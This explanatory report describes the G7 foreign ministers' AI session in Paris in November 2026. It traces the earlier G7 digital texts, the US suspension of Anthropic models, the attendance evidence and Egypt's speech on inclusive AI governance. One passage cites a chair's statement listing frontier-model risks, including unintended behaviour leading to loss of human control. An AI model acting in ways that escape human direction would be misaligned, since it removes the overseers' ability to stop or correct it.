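# The G7 foreign ministers' session on artificial intelligence with invited partners, Paris, 9 November 2026

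## The G7 and its work on AI before the Paris meeting

On 9 November 2026 the foreign ministers of the Group of Seven (G7) held a session on artificial intelligence in Paris and invited countries from outside the group. The G7 is an informal group of large advanced economies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part in its meetings. Two texts appeared around the session: the ministers' G7 (2026) joint declaration and a separate Paris Call for AI safety and security, which both countries and companies signed. Other parts of the G7 had been working on AI since the spring, and their work supplied much of the material for the foreign ministers' session.

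### How the group works

The leaders of six of these countries first met in 1975, and Canada joined them a year later. The group has no founding treaty. B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a Danish news report, describes it as a body without formal powers, whose members mainly coordinate policies and exchange views. When ministers "commit" to something in a G7 text, they make a political promise that no parliament ratifies and no court can enforce.

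Members keep many of these promises. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, puts members' compliance with the group's AI and quantum commitments at 74%, with the United States at 76%. For the digital commitments of the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the average was 91% and the American figure 84%. These scores need some care because G7 texts on AI contain many promises to hold discussions, which are much easier to keep than promises to change a law.

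Each calendar year, one G7 member holds the presidency, which means it hosts the meetings, sets the agenda and chooses the guests. France held it in 2026 and the United States follows in 2027. A presidency can make a subject a much higher priority. IAI (2025), the Italian institute of international affairs, found that Canada had put AI at the top of its agenda in 2025. The leaders failed to approve a final communiqué that year, but they agreed on separate texts about AI and quantum technology.

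Besides the annual leaders' summit, G7 ministers meet in separate "tracks" for foreign affairs, finance, digital policy and other subjects. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto lists digital ministers' meetings in Cernobbio-Como in October 2024 and in Montreal in December 2025. Leaders can assign a task to any track, but the tracks have no authority over one another, so the foreign ministers need not build on a text from the digital ministers.

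Invited partners are countries outside the G7 that the presidency asks to join part of a meeting. Seven governments cannot settle much about trade or technology alone, and an endorsement from Egypt or Kenya makes a text harder to dismiss as an arrangement among rich countries. But partners do not co-author the text. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea "support" the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which, according to its closing line, "reflects the outcome of the discussion between G7 members".

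Most of what outsiders learn about a closed session comes from readouts, the short accounts of a meeting that governments publish for their own public. After the digital ministers met in May, the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) listed the participants and named the state minister whom Tokyo had sent. The British government titled its account *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online* (2026). Both accounts seem accurate, but each government chose what it wanted its own readers to notice, so the absence of a subject from a readout is weak evidence that nobody raised it.

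### The declaration of 29 May

The digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, with Brazil, India and Kenya among the invited countries. They adopted the G7 (2026) *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology*, which lists secure AI first among four priorities. The others are AI openness and adoption by smaller firms, the resilience and resource use of the digital sector, and the protection of minors online.

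On secure AI, the ministers recognised that AI systems can have design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and that malicious people can misuse them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They said they would take "a pro-innovation approach" to these risks.

Their most specific commitment was to "initiate discussions" before the end of the French presidency on how to compare AI risk assessments. Those talks were to include the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that does much of the G7's technical work, and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government bodies that test AI. If a British laboratory and an American one use different methods to judge whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, neither government can easily rely on the other's result. Governments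 would need comparable methods before they could agree to accept each other's tests.

The ministers also commended the revised reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023. Developers who join the framework report voluntarily on how they follow an international code of conduct, and the OECD publishes their answers. The ministers planned to continue discussions among national experts about detecting AI-generated images and text. France contributed an open-source tool that runs several detectors on the same item so that users can cross-check the results.

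The declaration contains few commitments that a government could fail to meet. Its section on secure AI sets no test that developers must run before releasing a model and no level of capability that would trigger extra precautions, and it does not oblige governments to warn one another when something goes wrong. The declaration never uses the word "frontier". Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and governments worry about these models in particular because nobody has much experience of what they can do. The G7 ministers wrote instead of "advanced AI", and only to say that governments should be equipped to understand it. Because every member has to accept a text of this sort, the most reluctant member usually determines how strong it is. The declaration does not show which member that was.

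### The Évian summit

Within two weeks of the declaration, on 9 June, the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models up to then. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that on 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend two frontier models on grounds of national security, and that Anthropic shut them down worldwide without advance notice. According to B.T., Anthropic said that Washington had demanded that foreigners have no access. Kirton describes the measure as an executive order signed by President Trump. The accounts differ on the legal form, but companies and public bodies in the other six members lost the use of two leading models through a decision in which those countries had no part.

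Anthropic had developed Mythos to find software flaws so that defenders could repair them, but cybersecurity experts were already worried that attackers could use it to find the same flaws first, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. So the leaders who gathered at Évian-les-Bains on 15 June feared what the models could do to their banks and ministries, but also wanted to be allowed to use them.

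G7 leaders discussed AI on 17 June, the last day of the Evian summit. 首相官邸's *Ｇ７エビアン・サミット* (2026), a page from the Japanese prime minister's office, shows that the session was a working lunch. Its English title was "Ensuring a Safe, Rapid and Efficient Rollout of Artificial Intelligence". By Kirton's count, this was only the second time G7 leaders had met business executives in a formal summit session. The first was at Deauville in 2011, also under a French presidency, with guests from internet companies.

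Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all attended, according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026). They did not have the room to themselves. Bitter writes that the heads of leading AI companies from every G7 member took part, plus one from India. London Mercury's *Europe pushes AI sovereignty as G7 hosts tech leaders* names firms that fit this description:

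- Cohere from Canada
- Mistral from France
- Black Forest Labs from Germany
- Domyn from Italy
- Sakana AI from Japan
- Synthesia from the United Kingdom

Bitter takes the guest list as a sign that the other members no longer wanted to depend on American technology. That is plausible given the week they had just had, but a host might also invite one company per member out of ordinary diplomatic tact.

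Partner countries also took part in the lunch. *G7 Summit* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, calls it an "outreach session" and reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said there that the use of technology should rest on inclusivity, security and the public good.

Li (2026) reported in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* that the large AI companies asked for global rules on frontier AI while American strategic interests were increasingly shaping those rules. The other governments wanted access to advanced American models, and the leaders discussed a scheme under which "trusted partners" outside the United States could use them. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that Europe and the United States already used each other's technology and had connected financial systems, so both had an interest in letting citizens and firms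 use the best models safely. Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host, expected progress on access in the following weeks.

The leaders' written text on frontier models was narrower, a single paragraph in their growth statement. They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks, including those for the financial sector, while considering productivity and jobs. They asked the G7's cyber expert group, which brings together specialists from financial authorities, to "as appropriate, enhance information sharing and identify best practices". They also encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies. The statement does not mention the trusted-partner scheme or any rule for developers.

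Bitter goes somewhat further, reporting that the leaders unanimously agreed to "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. That wording is not in the growth statement, and Bitter does not name its source. Until the source is found, the wording is poor evidence of a deal on frontier models.

The growth statement does not explicitly assign foreign ministers any task on AI. In June the leaders treated AI mainly as a matter for finance ministries and cyber specialists.

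### The digital ministers return to the subject

By September public alarm about AI had grown, and Canada wanted something more ambitious. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, said that a global "technology stability" body would make sense, like the Financial Stability Board, through which financial authorities coordinate oversight of the world's financial system. On 22 September the Canadian AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the idea with G7 counterparts. Solomon said the board would evaluate models before their release (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Pre-release evaluation went well beyond anything in the May declaration or the Évian statement.

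The digital ministers met again online on 20 October, with AI security and the protection of minors on the agenda. France issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier AI models. A chair's statement carries less weight than a declaration because the presidency reports the discussion in its own name and the other members do not formally adopt the wording. The most detailed account is *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* by 春夏冬 (2026), a Japanese editor who worked from the Japanese government's provisional translation, so English versions of its phrases are approximate.

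Unlike the May declaration, the October statement is specifically about frontier models. The dangers it lists include unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, meaning that people could no longer reliably direct or stop a system. It repeats the May declaration's concern about misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. According to the statement, the ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage of a model's life, including before it reaches the market. It does not report that they agreed to require any of these measures.

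The statement says that G7 members need a coordinated and converging approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about risks and incidents. This is stronger than any comparable wording from May, but it doesn't explain how incident sharing would work. A system for sharing incidents would have to settle what counts as an incident, how fast a government must report it, who receives the report and what happens to a company's trade secrets. 春夏冬's account doesn't mention any of these details.

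The statement favours existing bodies over new ones. It cites the testing network from the May declaration, international and European standards organisations, an OECD working group and the Hiroshima reporting framework, all in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts. The number of organisations that had published answers under the framework rose from 19 in April 2025 to 31 by October 2026. 春夏冬 observes that relying on existing bodies suits Japan, which can contribute a process it already runs. The approach also suits companies, since they choose whether to report.

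One new body does appear in the statement, as a possibility. Among several ways to strengthen coordination, members considered a dedicated high-level group that would connect the G7's separate tracks, including when a serious and fast-moving problem with a frontier model cut across them. A footnote shows why somebody might want one. It lists four existing channels:

| Channel | Who takes part, or where it belongs |
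|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Not specified in the footnote |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies and centres |
| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities; finance track |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Foreign ministers' track |

If a new model began to break into banks across several countries, each of these groups could claim some responsibility for the problem, but none would clearly be in charge. The statement records that the ministers had been able to consider the high-level group, but they did not decide to create it.

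### What was left for the foreign ministers

The G7 had yet to decide whether the new high-level group would exist, who would sit on it and which ministry would lead. The foreign ministers had a direct interest in this because the Ise-Shima group belongs to their track. Canada's proposal for a board to evaluate models before release was harder to settle. The board would need a mandate, money and access to companies' unreleased systems, and it fits badly with October's preference for existing bodies. Diplomats would ordinarily negotiate the creation of such an institution.

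Access to American models was also a diplomatic matter. The leaders at Évian had discussed trusted partners but had not written down who would qualify or on what terms. Countries outside the G7 had at least as much reason as its members to ask about both.

Those countries had also had little say on frontier AI since the summer. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the October meeting only for the item on minors, while the G7 members and the OECD discussed AI security without them. Twenty days later the foreign ministers opened their own AI session to invited partners. By then France had less than two months left in its presidency, and anything it wanted to set up would soon depend on the United States, which would hold the presidency next.

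## The session of 9 November: who attended and what was discussed

The AI session took place on Monday 9 November, the first day of a two-day meeting that dealt mostly with wars. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Overcoming global challenges with strong partners*, published before the talks, listed AI third among the urgent subjects, after Ukraine and the Middle East. According to *G7 Foreign Ministers Adopt Statement Addressing Ukraine* (2026), a report by the Japanese agency Jiji Press, attention centred on whether American foreign policy would change after that month's midterm elections. Much of the public evidence about the AI session therefore comes from the invited partners, who had good reason to publicise their attendance at home.

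At 4:56 p.m. Paris time (5:56 p.m. in Cairo), the Egyptian newspaper El Watan published a report by Mohamed Abdel Aziz (2026) on the Egyptian minister's speech to the session. The session had probably begun by then, though ministries sometimes give newspapers a speech before the minister delivers it.

### Paris or Marseille

Two reports by the South Korean agency Yonhap, both carried by The Korea Herald, wrongly place the meeting in Marseille. *FM Cho to attend G7 foreign ministers' meeting in Paris next week* (2026) has Paris in the headline but Marseille in the text. *Top diplomats of S. Korea, France discuss ties, Ukraine war* (2026), published on 10 November, also gives Marseille, below a photograph of the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, welcoming South Korea's Cho Hyun to the meeting "in Paris, Monday".

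The ministers wrote in the G7 joint declaration that they had met "in Paris, on 9 and 10 November 2026", and the host government's copy has the same wording. The German announcement also gives Paris as the location, as does أخبار 24's *وزير الخارجية يشارك في اجتماعات مجموعة G7*, a Saudi news report with a group photograph of the participants there.

Yonhap's mistake probably comes from an earlier plan. The French foreign ministry's March press kit, *Réunion des ministres des Affaires étrangères* (France Diplomatie, 2026), announced a second ministerial meeting in Marseille in November. France later chose Paris instead, and there was no separate session in Marseille. Either Yonhap or the South Korean ministry seems to have kept the earlier location in its notes.

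*G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers the March meeting, which France held at an abbey in Vaux-de-Cernay, outside the capital. Its title could be mistaken for that of a readout of the November meeting.

### Who was in the room

According to the German Federal Foreign Office, France invited the foreign ministers of Ukraine, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and South Korea, and the director of the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, "has also been invited". Arab News' *Saudi FM takes part in G7 session on AI* (2026) lists the same five countries as attending the two-day meeting but does not mention the World Food Programme. The director's invitation makes sense for talks about Sudan or blocked shipping routes, and nothing connects the director with the AI session.

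Guests at the meeting did not necessarily attend every session, as the March meeting shows. The March programme had six working sessions, and all five countries invited that month joined the one on "Cross-cutting Threats and Sovereignty", which lasted about 80 minutes, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026). Later that morning the G7 ministers spent an hour on support for Ukraine, and the ministry lists the Ukrainian minister as the only guest at that session.

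Even an attendance list for a single session can be inaccurate. The Japanese readout of the March session on global governance lists Ukraine's minister, Andrii Sybiha, among those present. The session began at 3 p.m. and ran for about 75 minutes, but the French programme had Barrot welcoming Sybiha at 4:30 p.m., after the session was due to finish, and did not list Ukraine among its participants. Sybiha may have arrived early, but it seems more likely that an official in Tokyo copied the guest list for the whole meeting.

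There is direct evidence that two guests attended the November session. The Saudi Press Agency, in a report carried by Arab News, said Prince Faisal bin Farhan attended "an expanded session of the G7 and invited partners on artificial intelligence". El Watan reported that Egypt's Badr Abdelatty spoke at a session on AI governance. The two governments gave the session different names, but the day, city and subject match, so the reports almost certainly describe the same discussion. Each report comes from the minister's own side. A government could exaggerate its minister's contribution, but it would gain little by inventing a session that a dozen other delegations could deny.

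The evidence for the other three guests is indirect:

- **South Korea.** Cho was in Paris on the day. He held talks with Barrot on the sidelines, and Arab News reports that Prince Faisal met his South Korean counterpart too. Seoul had also told reporters on 5 November that it expected the meeting to address AI. But Yonhap's report of 10 November covers Cho's talks with Barrot and has nothing about what Cho did in the AI session.
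- **Ukraine.** A Japanese foreign ministry photograph shows Sybiha with the G7 ministers on Tuesday 10 November, the day after the session. Ukraine had other business in Paris on the Monday, since it was organising a donors' conference there with France and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development to repair the shelter over the Chornobyl reactor. Sybiha could have attended both events, or left one of them to a deputy.
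- **Brazil.** Its foreign minister appears in the German and Saudi lists of guests, and there is no photograph or report of a meeting to add to them. This is the thinnest case of the five.

All five guests were probably at the session. The Saudi account describes it as open to "invited partners" in general, and in March France admitted every guest to the session on cross-cutting threats but restricted the one on a particular war. AI is more like the first subject. This is an inference from the host's usual practice, and it does not establish that any particular minister, such as Brazil's, attended in person.

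The G7's own ministers may not all have attended in person either. The declaration shows that the seven governments and the EU's High Representative, its chief diplomat, took part in the meeting, but it identifies them only by office. The British copy carries Ed Miliband's name; Yvette Cooper had been Britain's foreign secretary in March. EconoTimes' *Paris G7 Talks Overlap With U.S.-Mediated Ukraine Talks in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that the State Department scheduled Marco Rubio's trip for 8 to 10 November without specifying which sessions he would join. Rubio attended only one day of the March meeting, and the Japanese readout of the first day mentions an American under secretary of state, who was probably there in his place. A deputy could also have represented the United States in the AI session.

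| Delegation | Minister | Evidence of presence in the AI session | Remarks on AI from the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Jean-Noël Barrot | Indirect: host, in Paris that day | None in the guests' accounts |
| Germany | Johann Wadephul | Indirect: met Prince Faisal in Paris that day | None in the guests' accounts |
| United Kingdom | Ed Miliband, going by the British copy of the declaration | Indirect: Prince Faisal met his British counterpart | None in the guests' accounts |
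| United States | Marco Rubio | Indirect: trip scheduled for 8–10 November | None in the guests' accounts |
| Japan | Toshimitsu Motegi | Indirect: at the meeting on 10 November | None in the guests' accounts; he discussed emerging technology at a press conference |
| Canada | Foreign minister (Anita Anand in March) | Indirect: joint declaration | None in the guests' accounts |
| Italy | Foreign minister (Antonio Tajani in March) | Indirect: joint declaration | None in the guests' accounts |
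| European Union | High Representative (Kaja Kallas in March) | Indirect: joint declaration | None in the guests' accounts |
| Saudi Arabia | Prince Faisal bin Farhan | Direct: Saudi Press Agency | A summary of the discussion, with nothing attributed to him |
| Egypt | Badr Abdelatty | Direct: El Watan | Yes, a summary of his speech |
| South Korea | Cho Hyun | Indirect: in Paris that day | None in Yonhap's reports |
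| Ukraine | Andrii Sybiha | Indirect: with the G7 ministers on 10 November | None found |
| Brazil | Foreign minister (Mauro Vieira in March) | Indirect: guest lists only | None found |
| World Food Programme | Director | None: invited to the meeting | None found |

### What the ministers discussed

The Saudi Press Agency gave the fullest description of the agenda, in two sentences. It reported that the session covered what rapid technical advances and frontier AI models mean for "the global strategic environment and international security". The session also covered ways to strengthen international coordination on AI risks, and how to balance innovation against the safe and responsible development and use of AI.

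Other sources partly support the Saudi account. The German government had expected a discussion of AI's effects on peace and security, which matches the first theme. The Egyptian minister called for international governance frameworks and described AI as an engine of growth, which fits the other two. But the Saudi wording is so general that it could have come from a French agenda circulated beforehand. It does not show who spoke on which theme, whether anyone disagreed, or how the time was divided.

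Several events of 2026 help explain why foreign ministers might have wanted to discuss these subjects, but neither the Saudi nor the Egyptian account reports a minister mentioning any of them.

**The strategic environment and international security.** The strategic environment is roughly the balance of power between states and what each expects the others to be able to do. A frontier model can change it by giving one government an ability that others lack or cannot see.

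In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures. Computers use such signatures to check that a message or software update comes from the claimed sender, and HAWK's designers meant it to resist future quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys and took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the strength of a 128-bit scheme, for instance, would reduce the work of an attack from about 2^128 steps to about 2^64.

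HAWK was not yet in use, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026). The discovery therefore did no damage. But a foreign ministry would worry that a government could find a similar flaw in a system its rivals already rely on and keep it secret. The price of the HAWK attack would deter few states, but many might struggle to get access to a model that could carry it out, because in November 2026 access still depended largely on a few American companies.

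On 21 November, twelve days after the Paris session, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. The ministers in Paris could not have discussed the result, though the negotiations were already public knowledge. An autonomous weapon need not contain a frontier model, but the two subjects overlap because the same foreign ministries deal with both, and because the United States, the G7's largest military power, preferred a nonbinding text in Geneva.

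**Coordination on AI risks.** On 21 October, the day after the G7 digital ministers discussed sharing information about incidents, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in the programming language. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, October 2026).

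Ideally, maintainers of such software prepare a fix in secret and release it everywhere at once, but this time word leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, fearing that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, December 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026).

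The outcome was fairly good, but the G7 seems to deserve little credit for it, because software maintainers and website operators did most of the work. The episode does show that coordination would have to be fast, since a leak in one country gives attackers everywhere the same head start, and a government that hears about it a day late has lost much of the time it needed to respond. Egypt and Brazil run the same software as France, which is a practical reason to include countries outside the G7 in any warning system.

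G7 finance ministers and central bank governors had already taken up this problem in Paris in May, with Mythos in mind. Adnkronos' *G7 Worried over Middle East Crisis Impact on Growth, Inflation* (2026) reports that they shared concerns about attackers using advanced AI against financial systems and agreed to compile countermeasures. Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026) summarizes a press conference after the second day, at which Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said they had agreed to strengthen information exchange. None of the five countries invited to Paris in November belongs to that group. If the foreign ministers wanted to add something on coordination, inviting outsiders was the obvious first step.

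**Innovation and safety.** *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting* (Digital Agency of Japan, 2026) shows that the digital ministers had already paired secure AI with wider adoption in May. The two goals are compatible in principle, since businesses adopt tools more readily when they trust them, but they conflict when a government has to decide whether people may use a particular model.

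The American order of June against Anthropic's models was such a case. It lasted nearly three weeks, until the models came back on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). Some of the users who lost access would have been defenders looking for flaws like those the PHP auditors found, so withdrawing a model can reduce safety in one place while improving it in another. "Balance" also means something different to a country that builds frontier models than to one that only buys access, and all five guests were closer to the buyer's position than the United States was.

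### A year after Niagara

The G7 foreign ministers had met a year earlier, on 11 and 12 November 2025, in Niagara, Canada. commonspace.eu's *G7 foreign ministers issue wide ranging statement after their meeting in Canada* (2025) reproduces their statement, which does not address AI, although Canada had made it a priority for the G7 leaders that year. The closest the statement comes to mentioning a digital threat is a line expressing concern about North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts.

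| Meeting | Invited countries | Main subjects for discussion with guests |
|---|---|---|
| Niagara, November 2025 | Brazil, India, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Ukraine | Maritime security, critical minerals, economic resilience, energy security |
| Vaux-de-Cernay, March 2026 | Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Ukraine | Peacekeeping and humanitarian aid, reconstruction, organised crime, maritime security, migration, critical minerals |
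| Paris, November 2026 | Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Ukraine | AI, the war in Ukraine, the Middle East |

The list of cross-border problems that France drew up for discussion with its guests in March still did not include AI. It was added to the foreign ministers' agenda at some point in the next seven months. Mythos, the American withdrawal order and the public alarm of the autumn all came in that period and together are the most likely explanation, though no minister is known to have given one.

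The guest list changed much less than the agenda. Brazil, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Ukraine came to all three meetings, and Egypt joined for the first time in Paris. The German Federal Foreign Office mentions the Egyptian and Saudi ministers' participation in its passage on the Middle East, and Ukraine was clearly invited because of the war there. France seems to have chosen its guests mainly because of the wars and then opened the AI session to them, so their presence is weak evidence of what the G7 wanted from outsiders on AI.

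Neither the German nor the Saudi list for November includes India. This is surprising because India had joined the foreign ministers in Niagara and Vaux-de-Cernay, and its prime minister had taken part in the leaders' lunch on AI at Évian.

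## Egypt: a speech on governance that includes developing countries

The most detailed account of a guest's remarks at the AI session is a four-paragraph summary of a speech by Egypt's foreign minister, Badr Abdelatty. It contains no direct quotations. Nile News, an Egyptian state television channel, published it on 9 November and credited it to the foreign ministry. El Watan ran nearly identical text under a reporter's name, so both reports effectively come from one source, the minister's own staff. The summary is good evidence of what Egypt wanted people at home to hear and fairly good evidence of what Abdelatty said, but it does not show how the other ministers responded.

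The same Nile News page had a headline about talks in Paris between Abdelatty and his Brazilian counterpart. This is stronger evidence than the guest lists alone that Brazil's foreign minister was in the city by the day of the session.

### What Abdelatty said

Abdelatty described AI as a main driver of economic growth, and of innovation in health, education, agriculture and public administration. He said countries had to use it to serve their people.

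He then described Egypt's national council for AI, national strategy and governance framework for 2026. He said Egypt was keen to use AI in government services and priority sectors, to work with private companies and to support research.

He mentioned Egypt's part in drafting the African Union's continental AI strategy and related Arab initiatives. He wanted African and Arab countries to take an effective part in both developing and governing AI, in ways that respect their own priorities and needs. He also called for balanced, inclusive international frameworks that would let every country benefit. The Arabic word translated here as "inclusive", *shamila*, can also mean "comprehensive", but "inclusive" fits better because the rest of the sentence is about all countries sharing in the opportunities. The summary ends with him praising the United Nations and welcoming its new scientific panel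 and Global Dialogue.

Abdelatty had made most of these points a year earlier in a speech at a technology conference, which covered the council, the strategy, government services, private partnerships and research, according to Egypt Independent's *Egypt takes serious steps toward building integrated national framework for AI governance* (2025). The 2026 framework is the main domestic addition. In Paris he seems to have presented Egypt's standing position, with little adjustment for the G7's agenda.

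That would help explain the largest gap in the summary, which contains nothing about cyberattacks, weapons or losing control of AI systems, although the session's first theme was international security. Abdelatty's request for international frameworks relates to the second theme, coordination, but he is not reported to have named a risk that countries should coordinate against.

Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, had been more direct in June. According to the Egyptian Presidency's *President El-Sisi Attends Session on AI Safe and Effective Deployment* (2026), he told the leaders' session at Évian that the risks of AI urgently needed to be addressed and averted. Egypt Today's *President El-Sisi attends session on AI safe and effective deployment* adds that participants discussed security risks, and thought that the lack of international governance made them worse and could undermine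 state sovereignty. The Egyptian government was therefore aware of these risks. Abdelatty may have left them to others in Paris, or his ministry may have cut them from a text meant for Egyptian readers.

### The Egyptian council and the 2026 framework

Egypt's cabinet created the National Council for Artificial Intelligence in November 2019, and the communications minister chairs it. The council makes policy, the communications ministry carries it out, a software engineering centre checks technical conformity, and sector regulators handle their own fields, according to *Egypt publishes AI governance framework & GenAI guidelines* in Middle East AI News, a newsletter written with AI assistance. Cairo Governorate's *Egypt advances AI strategy, digital governance* reports that the council approved an implementation plan for the 2025–2030 national strategy, with 56 progress indicators, at its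 first meeting under a new mandate.

The governance framework is much newer. Early in 2026, Mohamed Farahat, a lawyer who was lead expert for a national assessment of Egypt's readiness for AI, still listed a comprehensive framework among Egypt's needs (*Towards responsible use of artificial intelligence in science and research*, 2026). The council released its guide to the framework on 14 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Egypt* (2026).

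The framework divides AI systems into four tiers, as Middle East AI News describes them:

| Tier | Systems covered | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (red) | Systems that pose an unacceptable risk to sovereignty or fundamental rights | Prohibited |
| 2 (orange) | High-risk systems, including critical infrastructure and biometrics | "Dual check" |
| 3 (yellow) | Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots and deepfakes | Transparency and labelling |
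| 4 (green) | Standard software tools with minimal risk | Voluntary code of conduct |

The dual check combines an assessment of a system's ethical impact with a technical audit. A company that wanted to install face recognition at an airport, for example, would presumably have to pass both and face further oversight once the system was running.

The framework is not binding, although it uses words like "prohibited". An entry in the OECD's online catalogue of AI policies, *Guide to Egypt's National AI Governance Framework* (2026), classes it as a "non-binding" guidance document. A national contact point submitted the entry, so this is unlikely to be a misreading by outsiders. Middle East AI News predicts that enforcement measures will accompany the new guidelines. For now, a company that ignored the tiers would break no AI law, though it could still break Egypt's data protection rules.

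Legal 500, a guide to legal practice, reports that the government is working with a parliamentary committee on an AI bill that would create a regulator. On 24 November, two weeks after the Paris session, the newspaper Shorouk reported that the legislator Sahar Nasr was calling for a legislative and institutional framework for the uses of AI, which suggests that parliament had not yet passed one.

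The tiers also have limited relevance to frontier models, because they sort systems mainly by use. The same general-purpose model could fall in the yellow tier when it answers a student's questions and in the orange tier when it helps run a power station. Egypt has separate guidelines to curb malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but the developers of the most capable models are mostly in the United States and China, where Egyptian guidance has little force.

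Abdelatty's request for inclusive rules abroad contrasts with how Egypt has made its own. In *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt* (2026), the Association for Freedom of Thought and Expression (AFTE), an Egyptian rights group, found that officials had consulted widely among technology companies, technical experts, government bodies and international initiatives, but had left out parliament and civil society. The 2025 strategy, unlike the 2021 one, did not describe the experts who helped to write it. AFTE wants general references to human rights replaced with concrete obligations that would let people seek redress when an AI system harms them. A government that excludes people at home can still be unfairly excluded from international talks, so this doesn't refute Abdelatty's case for including developing countries. But including Egypt's government would not by itself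 give Egyptians a say in the rules.

### The African Union strategy

The African Union's Executive Council, which consists mainly of foreign ministers, endorsed the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024. The strategy covers 2025 to 2030 and aims to use AI for development, build up African capabilities, minimise risks, attract investment and strengthen cooperation. Member states are supposed to adopt national strategies and rules, and to invest in data, computing power and skills. The strategy is not a treaty, so each of the 55 members decides how much of this to do.

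It is hard to judge how much Egypt contributed to the text, because the claim in the Paris summary comes from Egypt's own foreign ministry. Egypt Independent, carrying a report from Egypt's state news agency, also credits the country with leading work on an Arab AI strategy. Egypt's ambition is well documented. *Egypt's national AI strategy*, from the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, sets out a role for the country in AI work at the African Union, the Arab League and the UN. On 28 June, according to the newspaper Akhbar El-Yom, Abdelatty opened the first round table of a UN initiative on AI and human development, which Egypt hosted at Al-Azhar University in Cairo.

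The strategy helps explain why Abdelatty asked for a part in *developing* AI as well as in governing it. Countries that only buy AI must accept products designed around other countries' languages, health systems and farms. International rules could partly address this, for example by requiring developers to test models in more languages. But rules cannot supply the chips, electricity and engineers that a country needs to build its own systems, which make up most of what governments would fund under the African strategy.

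### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created both bodies that Abdelatty welcomed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. Its job is to assess evidence about the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

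The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning. The Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, said at a briefing by the co-chairs that the panel is to update member states up to twice a year, according to a United Nations transcript.

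The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to all UN member states, and companies, researchers and civil society groups also take part. *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, said that the first Dialogue would be held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and that the UN's AI panel would release its first report there. Less than three weeks before the meeting, the European Union was still looking forward to that report, according to *EU Statement* (2026) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. A speaker in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, apparently a transcript of the Dialogue's opening session, hoped that countries would share experiences, learn from one another and strengthen cooperation.

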